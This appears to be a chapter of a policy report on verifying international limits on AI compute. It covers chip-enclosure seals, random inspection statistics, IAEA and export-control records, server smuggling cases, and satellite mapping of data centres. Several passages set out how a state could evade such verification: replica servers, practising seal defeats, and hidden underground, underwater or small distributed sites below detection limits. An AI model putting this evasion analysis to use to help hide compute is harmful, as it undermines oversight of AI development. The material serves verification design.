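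An enclosure for AI chips also has to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200. Air cooling needs openings in the enclosure's wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, and using radio signals to detect changes in the foam's shape. Researchers had used only metal probes to test an existing prototype that detects intrusion by radio, so its performance against probes made of other materials was unknown.

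The proposed first project is to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to data centres, then pay outside experts to attack the result. The estimated effort is 2 to 10 person-years, with something ready to deploy in one to three years.

### How repairs break seals

The enclosure could surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole building. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip. But a larger enclosure is more likely to contain something that needs repair, and an intruder who gets past one seal reaches more chips.

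Suppose, for illustration, that a site has 100,000 accelerators, with four in each server and 72 in each rack, and that each accelerator has a 5% chance per year of needing a repair that breaks the seal. The site would average 5,000 such repairs a year, or about 14 a day.

Suppose also that two inspectors attend each repair to check the old seal, watch the work and apply a new one, and that this takes an hour. The site would then require 10,000 inspector-hours a year. At 1,600 working hours per person, the verifier would need six or seven full-time inspectors for this site, and more to cover nights and weekends. If inspectors came once a week instead, about 96 repairs would be waiting at each visit, and the verifier would have to send 24 people to finish in an eight-hour day.

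With weekly visits, broken hardware would wait an average of 3.5 days for repair. The next table shows the effect of the enclosure's size if everything inside stops until then.

| Sealed unit | Seals at the site | Units that stay sealed for a year | Computing capacity lost to waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 100,000 | 95% | 0.05% |
| Server with 4 accelerators | 25,000 | 81% | 0.2% |
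| Rack with 72 accelerators | 1,389 | 2.5% | 3.5% |

Hardly any rack would go a year without being opened. Petrie and Aarne suggest that spare capacity could change that. At the same failure rate, if a rack could keep working with up to four failed accelerators, about 71% of racks would stay sealed all year. With eight, the share rises to 99%, but the operator has to buy 12.5% more hardware than it needs. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with strong political backing.

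Spares are also easier to use in a rack like Nvidia's NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches, than in the grid that links Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

Nuclear inspectors face a smaller version of this problem. Sweden's planned repository for spent fuel will seal and unseal transport casks about once a day for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) concludes that sending inspectors for every seal would place a heavy burden on the IAEA. As the title indicates, the alternative is for the state's own staff to handle the seals.

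Technicians at a data centre could do the same under the verifier's cameras. However, Johnston and Warner stress that a seal is only as good as the way people store, install, inspect and dispose of it. The operator's staff would then control several of these steps, and the verifier would have to account for every unused seal on site.

### Seals against a state that must stay hidden

Given the Los Alamos results, a state's laboratories could presumably defeat any ordinary seal. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya accepts seals as a helpful layer but doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, achieve full assurance against a highly capable adversary. Cankaya's design therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards constantly watch the equipment.

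Ansari argues that AI agreements should aim for evidence of tampering, as the IAEA does, rather than perfect protection. A state that wants to cheat secretly for years has to avoid detection every time, since the verifier needs to catch it only once. Petrie and Aarne similarly think it would be difficult to break the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection, although some Cold War seals have reportedly been broken.

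Repeated random inspections can make an operator likely to be caught even if each inspection usually misses a tampered seal. Suppose an operator tampers with ten servers, since a few altered devices may be enough to connect pods past a bandwidth limit. Each month the verifier inspects a random tenth of all servers, and inspecting an altered server has a 20% chance of exposing the tampered seal. Each altered server then has a 2% chance of discovery per month. If these chances are independent, the operator has a 91% chance of being caught within a year.

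This argument is weak because it assumes that inspections succeed or fail independently. Cankaya notes that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only methods that have proved reliable. The 20% might then be the chance that the verifier's inspection can detect the attacker's method at all. If it can, random checks will almost certainly find one of the ten servers within the year, but if it can't, no number of checks will, so the overall chance of detection stays at 20%.

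Adding a different kind of check would help here, while more inspections of the same kind would add little. If the verifier adds a second type of seal with an independent 20% chance of exposing the operator's method, the total chance of exposure rises from 20% to 36%. This is a reason to combine seals that work on different principles, as the IAEA does with fibre-optic loops and metal caps, and to add cameras.

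A low chance of detection may still deter cheating. Cankaya cites a model from computer security in which a covert cheater refrains when the probability of being caught, times the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. If that probability is 20%, the loss has to be more than five times the gain. The loss may be that large for a state that would lose trade or allies, but it is less likely to be enough if the state expects a decisive military advantage from its secret AI model.

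Deterrence also depends on whether the verifier can prove that a broken seal was deliberate. Technicians in a busy data centre will damage some seals by accident. In the example with 25,000 sealed servers, inspecting a tenth each month means 2,500 checks. If 1% of seals have innocent damage, inspectors will find about 25 suspicious ones a month, and an operator could claim that a tampered seal was one of these. Cankaya recommends that both sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either malfunction or malice. For a damaged seal, inspectors might start with the camera recordings and then open the server to compare its chips with the inventory.

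## Inspection records from nuclear safeguards and chip export checks

Opening a server to compare its chips with an inventory is similar to how nuclear inspectors have checked fuel and containers for decades. The IAEA has the longest record of checking states' declarations on site. US export officers have a shorter record, but it concerns AI chips directly, because they visit foreign buyers to check whether restricted goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork.

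### What inspectors do

A nuclear inspection starts from a declaration, in which the state reports how much nuclear material it holds, where it keeps the material and the layout of each building. Inspectors compare the declaration with the operator's own records, then count the containers and read their identity numbers. A container with the right number may not hold the declared material, so they also measure the radiation from some containers and send small samples to a laboratory. They walk through the building to see whether it matches the drawings, and they wipe surfaces with cloths because dust can show what the operator has processed there.

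At some nuclear fuel factories, the operator files a declaration every day without knowing when inspectors will come, so it can't adjust its figures to match what they measure. A data centre could likewise list the accelerators in each rack every day, on paper if necessary. If an operator has several sites, inspectors would sometimes have to visit them all at once, because the operator could otherwise move the same chips between sites and have them counted twice.

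Inspectors also need an independent figure to compare with the declared total. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Production records would show how many chips ought to exist, and a shortfall would be a reason to search. Aarne and Petrie also expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to the body that runs the registry, much as these agencies do for nuclear weapons technology.

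*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Its tools for locating chips include challenge inspections, which one state demands because it suspects another of cheating. Inspections could become fewer as tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips became available.

### How many items to check

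Inspectors can't test every item at a large site, so they pick some at random. If a share p of the items violates the rules, each pick misses the violations with probability 1 − p, and n picks all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of items violate the rules, inspectors who check 300 items have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

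| Share of items that violate | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |

If the same share of items is in violation, 300 checks have about the same chance of finding a violation at a site with 100,000 accelerators as at one with a million. The chance is slightly higher at a small site because inspectors don't check the same item twice. It is 97% at a site with 1,000 items, ten of which are in violation.

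Smaller violations take many more checks to find. In the earlier example, an operator alters ten of 25,000 servers (0.04%) to get around a bandwidth limit. Three hundred checks would have only an 11% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and inspectors would have to open about 6,500 servers for a 95% chance.

A clean inspection can also miss a lot of computing power. If 300 random checks find nothing wrong at a site with 100,000 declared accelerators, inspectors can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are missing or fake, which could still be almost 1,000 chips. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about nine and a half months.

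The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they check. If they recognise only one in five, 300 checks at a 1% violation rate have a 45% chance of finding at least one violation, rather than 95%. As with seals, extra checks don't help against a trick that fools every inspector, such as a convincing replica of a server.

### The IAEA's record

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Inspectors visit some sites far more often than others. The agency plans its visits around how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into a weapon. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month, plutonium in spent fuel within three months and low-enriched uranium within a year.

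A verifier of AI chips could set its intervals similarly. It would take 1,000 missing H100s most of a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, so a visit every few months might be enough, but 10,000 would need about a month.

North Korea's case shows what inspectors can find at a declared site. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratories estimated the age of the plutonium from how much of it had decayed into americium. The ages pointed to several operations over several years, so North Korea had probably separated more than it declared, but the samples couldn't show how much more. The IAEA asked to see two places where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation, and North Korea refused.

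North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, readmitted them in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists as one of the agency's goals being ready to return if the country asks.

The IAEA has detected nuclear material at undeclared locations in Iran, according to the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the agency's board. Inspections stopped completely after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear installations in June 2025, as the IAEA (2025) told its board that September. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had not affected, but full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). An AI agreement could also lose its inspectors during a crisis, when the other side would most want to know how the chips were being used.

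The IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme because it inspected only what Iraq had declared. Until 1991, inspectors regularly checked the declared nuclear material at the Tuwaitha research centre and reported no diversion, while Iraq ran part of the programme in other buildings at the same centre. The agency learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War. Member states responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Similarly, a perfect count of the chips in declared data centres would miss undeclared chips, and finding those takes different methods.

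### US checks on exported chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the chip export rules, also inspects some exports after they arrive, in visits it calls end-use checks. A specialist picks a shipment or buyer that looks risky, and the bureau arranges the visit with the foreign government or company. An officer then checks whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as the licence or rules require. The specialist's supervisor rates the check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. An unfavourable rating means there are signs of a violation, and an unverified rating means the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the buyer refused access.

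Few people do this work. Axios (2025) reported that the bureau had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his July testimony to a House committee, Kessler (2026) said that 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad and that enforcement resources were spread too thin. He asked for money to raise the number to 65.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the year to September 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Export control officers made about 88% of the checks, an average of about 135 each if there were 12 officers throughout the year. The total covers every kind of controlled export, not only AI chips.

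The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that many checks in China were late or never happened. In the year to September 2024, the bureau selected 174 of about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check. The 1.8 million includes ordinary goods, so the percentage selected is a poor measure of how well the checks cover sensitive ones. Of 642 checks selected over five years, 99 were still open in the bureau's records, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. In 13 other cases with bad results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list that triggers closer scrutiny of later exports. The bureau's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

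The bureau aims its checks at suspicious shipments. This is sensible for catching smugglers, but nobody can work out from the results how common violations are among all exports. If the 174 checks had been a random sample and 1% of exports had violated the rules, the checks would have had an 83% chance of finding at least one violation.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia or Belarus, describes inconsistent targeting. One specialist searched shipments 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. Of 676 checks, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 (about one in seven) unverified. A verifier of AI chips could aim most checks at suspicious sites and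 choose the rest at random. The random checks would let it estimate the overall violation rate.

#### The smuggling cases

In several recent cases, prosecutors have described the kind of diversion that inspectors have to detect. The largest case concerns servers made by Super Micro, a US manufacturer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, from March 2026, alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. The defendants allegedly sent large numbers of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

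When the manufacturer sent auditors to check the stock, the defendants allegedly showed them non-working replicas, of which they had made thousands. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, one auditor was away at entertainment paid for by the buyer and received photographs and videos of the replicas instead of seeing them. The defendants then allegedly prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors did not say whether the replicas fooled the inspecting officer.

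Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

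The other cases involve allegedly false paperwork. On 1 October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of using false documents to send restricted servers to China through third countries. Prosecutors say the documents named customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which such exports needed no licence. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order for 27 servers with H100 chips, worth about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged accomplice later wrote in an email that all 27 had gone to China. If each server held the usual eight accelerators, the order contained more than 13 times the 16 H100s that the draft superintelligence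 treaty would allow outside monitored sites. In another case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people named companies in Thailand as the buyers of servers bound for China.

The indictment against Lui cites bank records and emails. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras recorded the alleged preparation of the replicas. An officer counting boxes would not see this evidence, which supports the view that inspections work best alongside intelligence and financial records. The known cases are also a biased sample, because smugglers who left less evidence are less likely to be indicted.

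Two weaknesses of the end-use check may be harder to fix than they seem. Because the bureau arranges visits beforehand, a dishonest buyer has time to prepare. Unannounced visits would remove that time, but they need the host country's advance consent, which IAEA inspectors have under their agreements with states and US officers generally lack. The check also relies on appearance, and chips are harder to verify than uranium.

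### How chips differ from nuclear material

Plutonium and enriched uranium emit radiation at characteristic energies, so a detector can often identify them through the wall of a container. A working AI accelerator in a box emits no such radiation, and the labels and serial numbers used to identify it can be copied.

Inspectors can still test a chip by making it compute. They could pick a server at random, disconnect it from all networks so that no other machine can help, and run a calculation whose answer they already know. A replica would fail, and a slower chip would take too long. The test needs no signature from the chip, so it would still work if public-key cryptography were broken. At 15 minutes each, 300 tests would take two inspectors about five working days. Servers in a warehouse have no power or cooling, so inspectors would have to bring them to a test bench.

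Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material. Nuclear plants handle much of their material as liquid or powder, which they can measure only approximately. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% may be unable to account for up to 80 kilograms, and the IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough for a bomb. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so an honest inventory has no measurement error and even one missing chip is a real discrepancy.

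Past use is also harder to verify for chips than for nuclear material. A state has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium before it can make a weapon, and both processes leave physical traces, such as those in the samples that contradicted North Korea's declaration. An accelerator that trained a forbidden model last month is physically no different from one that answered customers' questions. Inspectors can therefore establish that chips are present or switched off, but not what the chips did between visits, unless meters or other recorders were running.

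The threshold for a significant loss is also less stable for chips than for plutonium. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, while better algorithms keep lowering the computing needed for a given level of AI ability. Inspectors who now need to detect a loss of 1,000 chips may need to detect a loss of 100 in a few years, which takes ten times as many checks under the sampling formula.

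### Managed access

An inspector counting chips in a data centre could also see the layout of the cluster, a customer's name on a cabinet or a screen left on, all of which could be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. Arms-control negotiators faced the same problem and settled on managed access, which lets the host hide things unrelated to the inspection. If this stops inspectors from answering a legitimate question, the host must try to offer another way to answer it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may cover equipment, remove papers and log computers off, and it may limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms, which they choose at random.

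Managed access suits counting chips fairly well. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents without power, so an operator can switch off a server and open it to show inspectors the hardware without revealing the model it was running. Drives that keep their data could stay covered. The operator would lose some computing time while the servers were off, and inspectors would still learn the size of the cluster, which some companies and most militaries would rather hide. Declaring the number of chips reveals the cluster's size anyway, so an operator that won't disclose it can't take part in an agreement that limits it.

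States have less experience with inspections that one state demands against another's wishes. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows these challenge inspections, but no member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. States may have held back because an unfounded accusation is embarrassing, or because they didn't want to expose their sources. The draft superintelligence treaty relies on challenge inspections to find hidden chips, but chemical disarmament provides no precedent for using them.

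### Devices that show only pass or fail

The radiation from a nuclear warhead can reveal its design, so the owner won't let a foreign inspector see the readings. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on devices that take the measurement behind a barrier and show only a green or red light, for example to confirm that a container holds more than an agreed mass of plutonium. A device that records an AI accelerator's supply current could keep its detailed trace private in the same way.

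Both sides then have to trust the box. The operator fears that it secretly stores the readings, and the verifier fears that someone has rigged it to show green. A common remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the verifier choose at random which one to use and which to take apart. If one box in ten has a hidden fault, taking apart a single box finds it 10% of the time, so this works well only against cheating that affects many of the boxes. Electronics can also contain faults too small to find by inspection.

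### Comparing warheads without learning their design

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston showed how an inspector could use a measurement without electronics to confirm that two warheads are the same, while learning nothing else about either. The name comes from computer science, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

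One warhead serves as the template, and both sides must accept that it is genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object to an array of detectors, each a small tube of gel in which a passing neutron can leave a visible bubble. Thick or dense parts of the warhead block more neutrons, so the pattern of bubbles forms an image of the design.

The owner hides the picture by putting bubbles into each tube before the test. Each tube gets an agreed total minus the number of bubbles that the template should add. If the total is 1,000 and the template should add 200 bubbles behind a thick part and 800 behind a thin one, the owner puts 800 in the first tube and 200 in the second. After the test, both tubes hold about 1,000, as does every other tube. The inspector already knew this total and so learns nothing from the counts.

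Random variation in the counts could have revealed the warhead's thickness. Neutrons arrive at random, and a count with an average of N typically varies by about the square root of N. If the owner loaded exactly 800 bubbles and neutrons added an average of 200, the final number would vary by only about 14, and an inspector who repeated the test could work out the thickness from that spread. The owner therefore draws the loaded number at random too, with the same square-root variation, so the total varies by about 32 in every tube, whatever the warhead's design.

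With a fake warhead, the picture would no longer be flat. If a substitute part let 400 neutrons leave bubbles instead of 200, the tube would hold about 1,200 bubbles, which is six times the normal variation away from 1,000. The owner might try to hide this by loading the tubes to match the fake. To catch this, the owner has to prepare two sets of tubes, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the template and which goes behind the other warhead. A set matched to the fake would have an even chance of ending up behind the template and exposing the trick. Over five rounds, the chance of exposure rises to 97%.

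This measure is strictly physical. The secret is in the number of loaded bubbles, and a quantum computer would not help either side. The 2014 results came from simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tested the idea in a laboratory, using arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads, and could tell different arrangements apart. Nobody has published a test on a real warhead. The protection also holds only if the owner is honest and careful, because any mismatch leaves a pattern in the tubes.

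Verifiers could use the same principle in a data centre, comparing a server with a reference to look for an added radio or network card. A genuine reference would be easier to get than for warheads, since the verifier could buy a server from the maker. But neutrons respond to shape and material, so the measurement would be the same whichever model the server runs. Operators guard their weights, code and customers' data far more closely than the arrangement of parts in a server, and managed access can usually protect that arrangement at much lower cost.

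## Observing data centres from outside

Managed access helps only if inspectors already know which building to visit. To find other AI sites, a verifier has to rely on what can be learned from outside about their buildings, heat, power supply and paperwork. This requires no cryptographic signatures from devices at the site. But the best public evidence for the method comes from mapping data centres whose owners were mostly not hiding them.

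### Signs of an AI data centre

Large AI sites remove heat with equipment too big to fit indoors. The research organisation Epoch AI maps such sites, and according to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. No single feature is decisive. In China, for example, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation.

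Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2, with pixels ten metres wide, can show cleared land and new buildings. Recognising equipment takes pixels about 50 centimetres wide, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and Epoch AI wants 30 centimetres or less to count fans.

Construction can reveal a data centre long before it opens. At a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, the first AI building opened 20 months after land clearing began, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show the layout of the foundations, which may help an analyst estimate the number of racks.

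Public records add details that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US operators normally need a permit that states the number of generators and the power of each. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Utilities sometimes publish the capacity of a grid connection. In 2024 the Memphis utility labelled two substations at xAI's Colossus data centre on a satellite image, one at 8 MW and a planned one at 150 MW. A third, unlabelled substation was about as big as the second, and the utility later confirmed that this substation would supply another 150 MW.

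Chip purchases can also point to data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the company. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Even a complete list of owners would not show where the chips are. Baker and colleagues suggest also asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment.

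Outside observation has already exposed false or premature claims. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the site's steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion that August. At Colossus, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane showed 35. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* describes satellite evidence that the company's second site had only 350 MW of cooling when xAI was claiming a gigawatt.

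### Epoch AI's map

Epoch AI usually learns about a site from news, company announcements, social media or other databases, and then looks for it in satellite images. Reports of Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, for instance, led it to a large area of freshly cleared land there. It recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

By December 2026 the map covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power that goes to computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that these sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The September edition covered 86 sites, with an estimated 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

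The missing half is not necessarily hidden, since most of the mapped sites are in the United States and the project leaves out most facilities that opened before 2024. But the project relies on news and permits, so the 46% is little guide to how well it would find a site that a state wants to keep secret, since such a state can control the permits and much of the news.

### From cooling equipment to chips

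The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, shows how the estimate works.

1. **Cooling.** Close-up images show rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which Epoch AI identifies as air-cooled chillers. It estimates the capacity of one unit from its number of fans, using specifications for hundreds of cooling products.
2. **Power.** Multiplying that capacity by the number of units, then dividing by an allowance for heat from other equipment, gives the IT power. Multiplying by a second ratio, typically 1.2 to 1.4, gives the total power of the facility. At Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates, some based on cooling and others on chips or direct reports. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and it settled on 147 MW. Dividing by 1.4 leaves about 105 MW of IT power per building.
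3. **Chips.** Epoch AI lists 824 MW of IT power for the whole site, equivalent to about eight such buildings. If all the accelerators are Nvidia B200s, each draws 1,200 watts. The rest of the servers and the network raise this by a factor of 1.74, to about 2.1 kilowatts per chip. The site could therefore run about 395,000 of them.
4. **Computing capacity.** In the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses for comparison, a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The site would then equal about 1.0 million H100s, close to Epoch AI's published figure of 1.02 million.

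Epoch AI compared its cooling model's estimates with other values where it had them, such as a known number of chips, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. It had adjusted the model using the same values, so errors at unfamiliar sites may be larger. Further analysis suggests that 80% of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Estimates made from outside are accurate enough to rank sites but not to check an inventory. For a less well documented site with an estimated 395,000 chips, an error of up to a factor of 1.4 would mean the true number could be anywhere from about 280,000 to 550,000. An operator could declare 395,000 chips and keep 150,000 more in the same buildings without contradicting the estimate, which is one reason to check chips on site.

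Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes large errors in power estimates. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The standard Amazon data centre has no obvious external fans, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium accelerators.

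A correct estimate of a data centre's cooling capacity can still be a poor guide to its power. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven towers with two fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matches the capacity in a permit document. The formula implies at least 175 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives only 79 MW for each of the three operating buildings. Spare towers might explain part of the difference. This suggests that a verifier should treat installed cooling as an upper limit unless it has other evidence.

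The type of chip adds further uncertainty because it cannot be seen from outside. Epoch AI infers it from who owns the site, when the site opened and which chips that company was buying. At Omaha, the first and third buildings have the same estimated power, but the third, which is two years newer, has nearly three times the computing capacity. At the Huawei site, 170 MW supports the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, while the same power at Abilene would support about 210,000. A verifier that assumed the wrong generation of chip could therefore estimate the power correctly but misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of two or three.

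### Tests of thermal and satellite detection

There appears to be no published test of how reliably thermal imaging finds unknown data centres on land, although it seems a natural way to look for buildings that give off megawatts of heat. The Federation of American Scientists lists this as future research and notes that HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can take thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, which is probably fine enough to show useful detail on individual buildings. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to work out whether a known site is running, but a verifier could seldom fly drones over a rival state.

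The closest academic test, *FusionNet* (2025), detected cement plants in China from thermal and short-wave infrared satellite images with 90.6% accuracy. Short-wave infrared worked better than thermal images alone. The result may not apply to data centres, because cement kilns run far hotter than anything in one. The accuracy would also be too low for a nationwide search. If the program made mistakes at the same rate on other buildings, checking 100,000 industrial sites would produce about 9,400 false alarms.

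Analysts generally use ordinary satellite images to confirm sites they already know about. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) started from vendors' records, then used images to check that each address matched a plausible building. It warns that the images can be out of date and may miss recent construction. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could identify even very large data centres from scratch, because many look too generic.

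Price is a smaller obstacle for a state. Commercial images cost from about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over a country the size of China would cost at least $144 million. Analysts could use free images to narrow the search to places with recent construction, but they would still have to decide which of many new industrial buildings contained accelerators.

### How small a site can escape detection

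Published estimates of the smallest detectable site differ because they describe different tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable above about 10 MW, roughly 10,000 H100s, and warn that they might fail below that. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, since smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings without distinctive equipment. Epoch AI lists sites under 100 MW as a gap in its coverage.

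The next table shows how long a site of each size would need to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It assumes one kilowatt per H100, as Koopmanschap and Barten do, and chips running at 40% of peak speed.

| Site size | H100s | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Chance of finding it from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 3 days | Good if the owner does not hide it |
| 50 MW | 50,000 | 6 days | Bottom of the range that the Federation of American Scientists studied |
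| 10 MW | 10,000 | 1 month | Lower limit of reliable satellite detection |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 9.5 months | Doubtful |
| 16 kilowatts | 16 | 50 years | Practically none |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which a 10 MW site could reach in three days. The 10 MW detection limit assumes that nobody is disguising the site, so the limit is probably higher for a state trying to hide one.

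### Sites that defeat the method

A data centre inside another industry's premises is hard to pick out because the surrounding facilities also have substations, cooling and heavy power use. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even at an ordinary site, analysts can wrongly attribute a nearby substation to the data centre. Baker and colleagues propose adding inspections of suspect sites, including checks for hidden rooms in declared data centres.

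Putting a data centre underground hides its buildings and possibly much of its equipment. The site still needs electricity and has to get rid of as much heat as one above ground. Excavation is also visible, so a verifier's best chance to detect the site may come during construction. Nobody has published a measured detection rate for underground data centres.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered an underwater data centre with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW. They concluded that thermal images would probably not reveal it while it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones might do slightly better, but it would be hard to tell where a sound came from.

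A data centre in a sealed capsule on the seabed would be hard to maintain. While Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Common repairs, such as reseating network connectors, require someone to touch the hardware, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment instead. Laying the power cable would also require a specialised ship. These ships normally broadcast their position, and Teague and colleagues estimate that there are perhaps 20 to 30 in the world. They think underground or disguised sites on land are a more likely way to evade an agreement.

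Chips spread over many small buildings are the hardest to detect from outside, because none of the buildings needs unusual cooling or a new grid connection. Rahman's cheapest simulated run above the EU threshold used 34 sites of 16 accelerators each, hundreds of times smaller than the limit for satellite detection. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites work together as one data centre.

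Koopmanschap and Barten also expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations come to need less computing. They argue that if chip tracking worked perfectly from the start, the verifier would have to search only once, for chips made before the agreement. Even that search could be hard, given the 3.4 million chips without a clearly identified owner. If 1% of them were hidden and each matched an H100, they would fill three 10 MW sites.

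### What the chips are doing

Satellite images can sometimes show that a site is running. Many satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured streaks in the picture. Epoch AI used these streaks and vapour above the cooling towers to judge when each building at the Huawei site began operating. In March 2026 one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as operational until May.

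A spinning fan shows that a data centre needs cooling, but not whether its chips are being used for training or inference. Both can require the same number of cooling towers when run on the same chips, and average power use at large sites, typically 60% to 80% of capacity, does not distinguish them. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a site, let alone for which model. A meter that takes frequent readings of the power feed may detect the regular power swings of a large training run, but satellites pass too rarely to record them.

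Outside observation is therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. The IAEA already has a team that analyses satellite images for nuclear safeguards. An AI verifier could do the same, and use an image of cooling towers beside an undeclared building as grounds to request a visit.

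## Design studies of physically contained data centres

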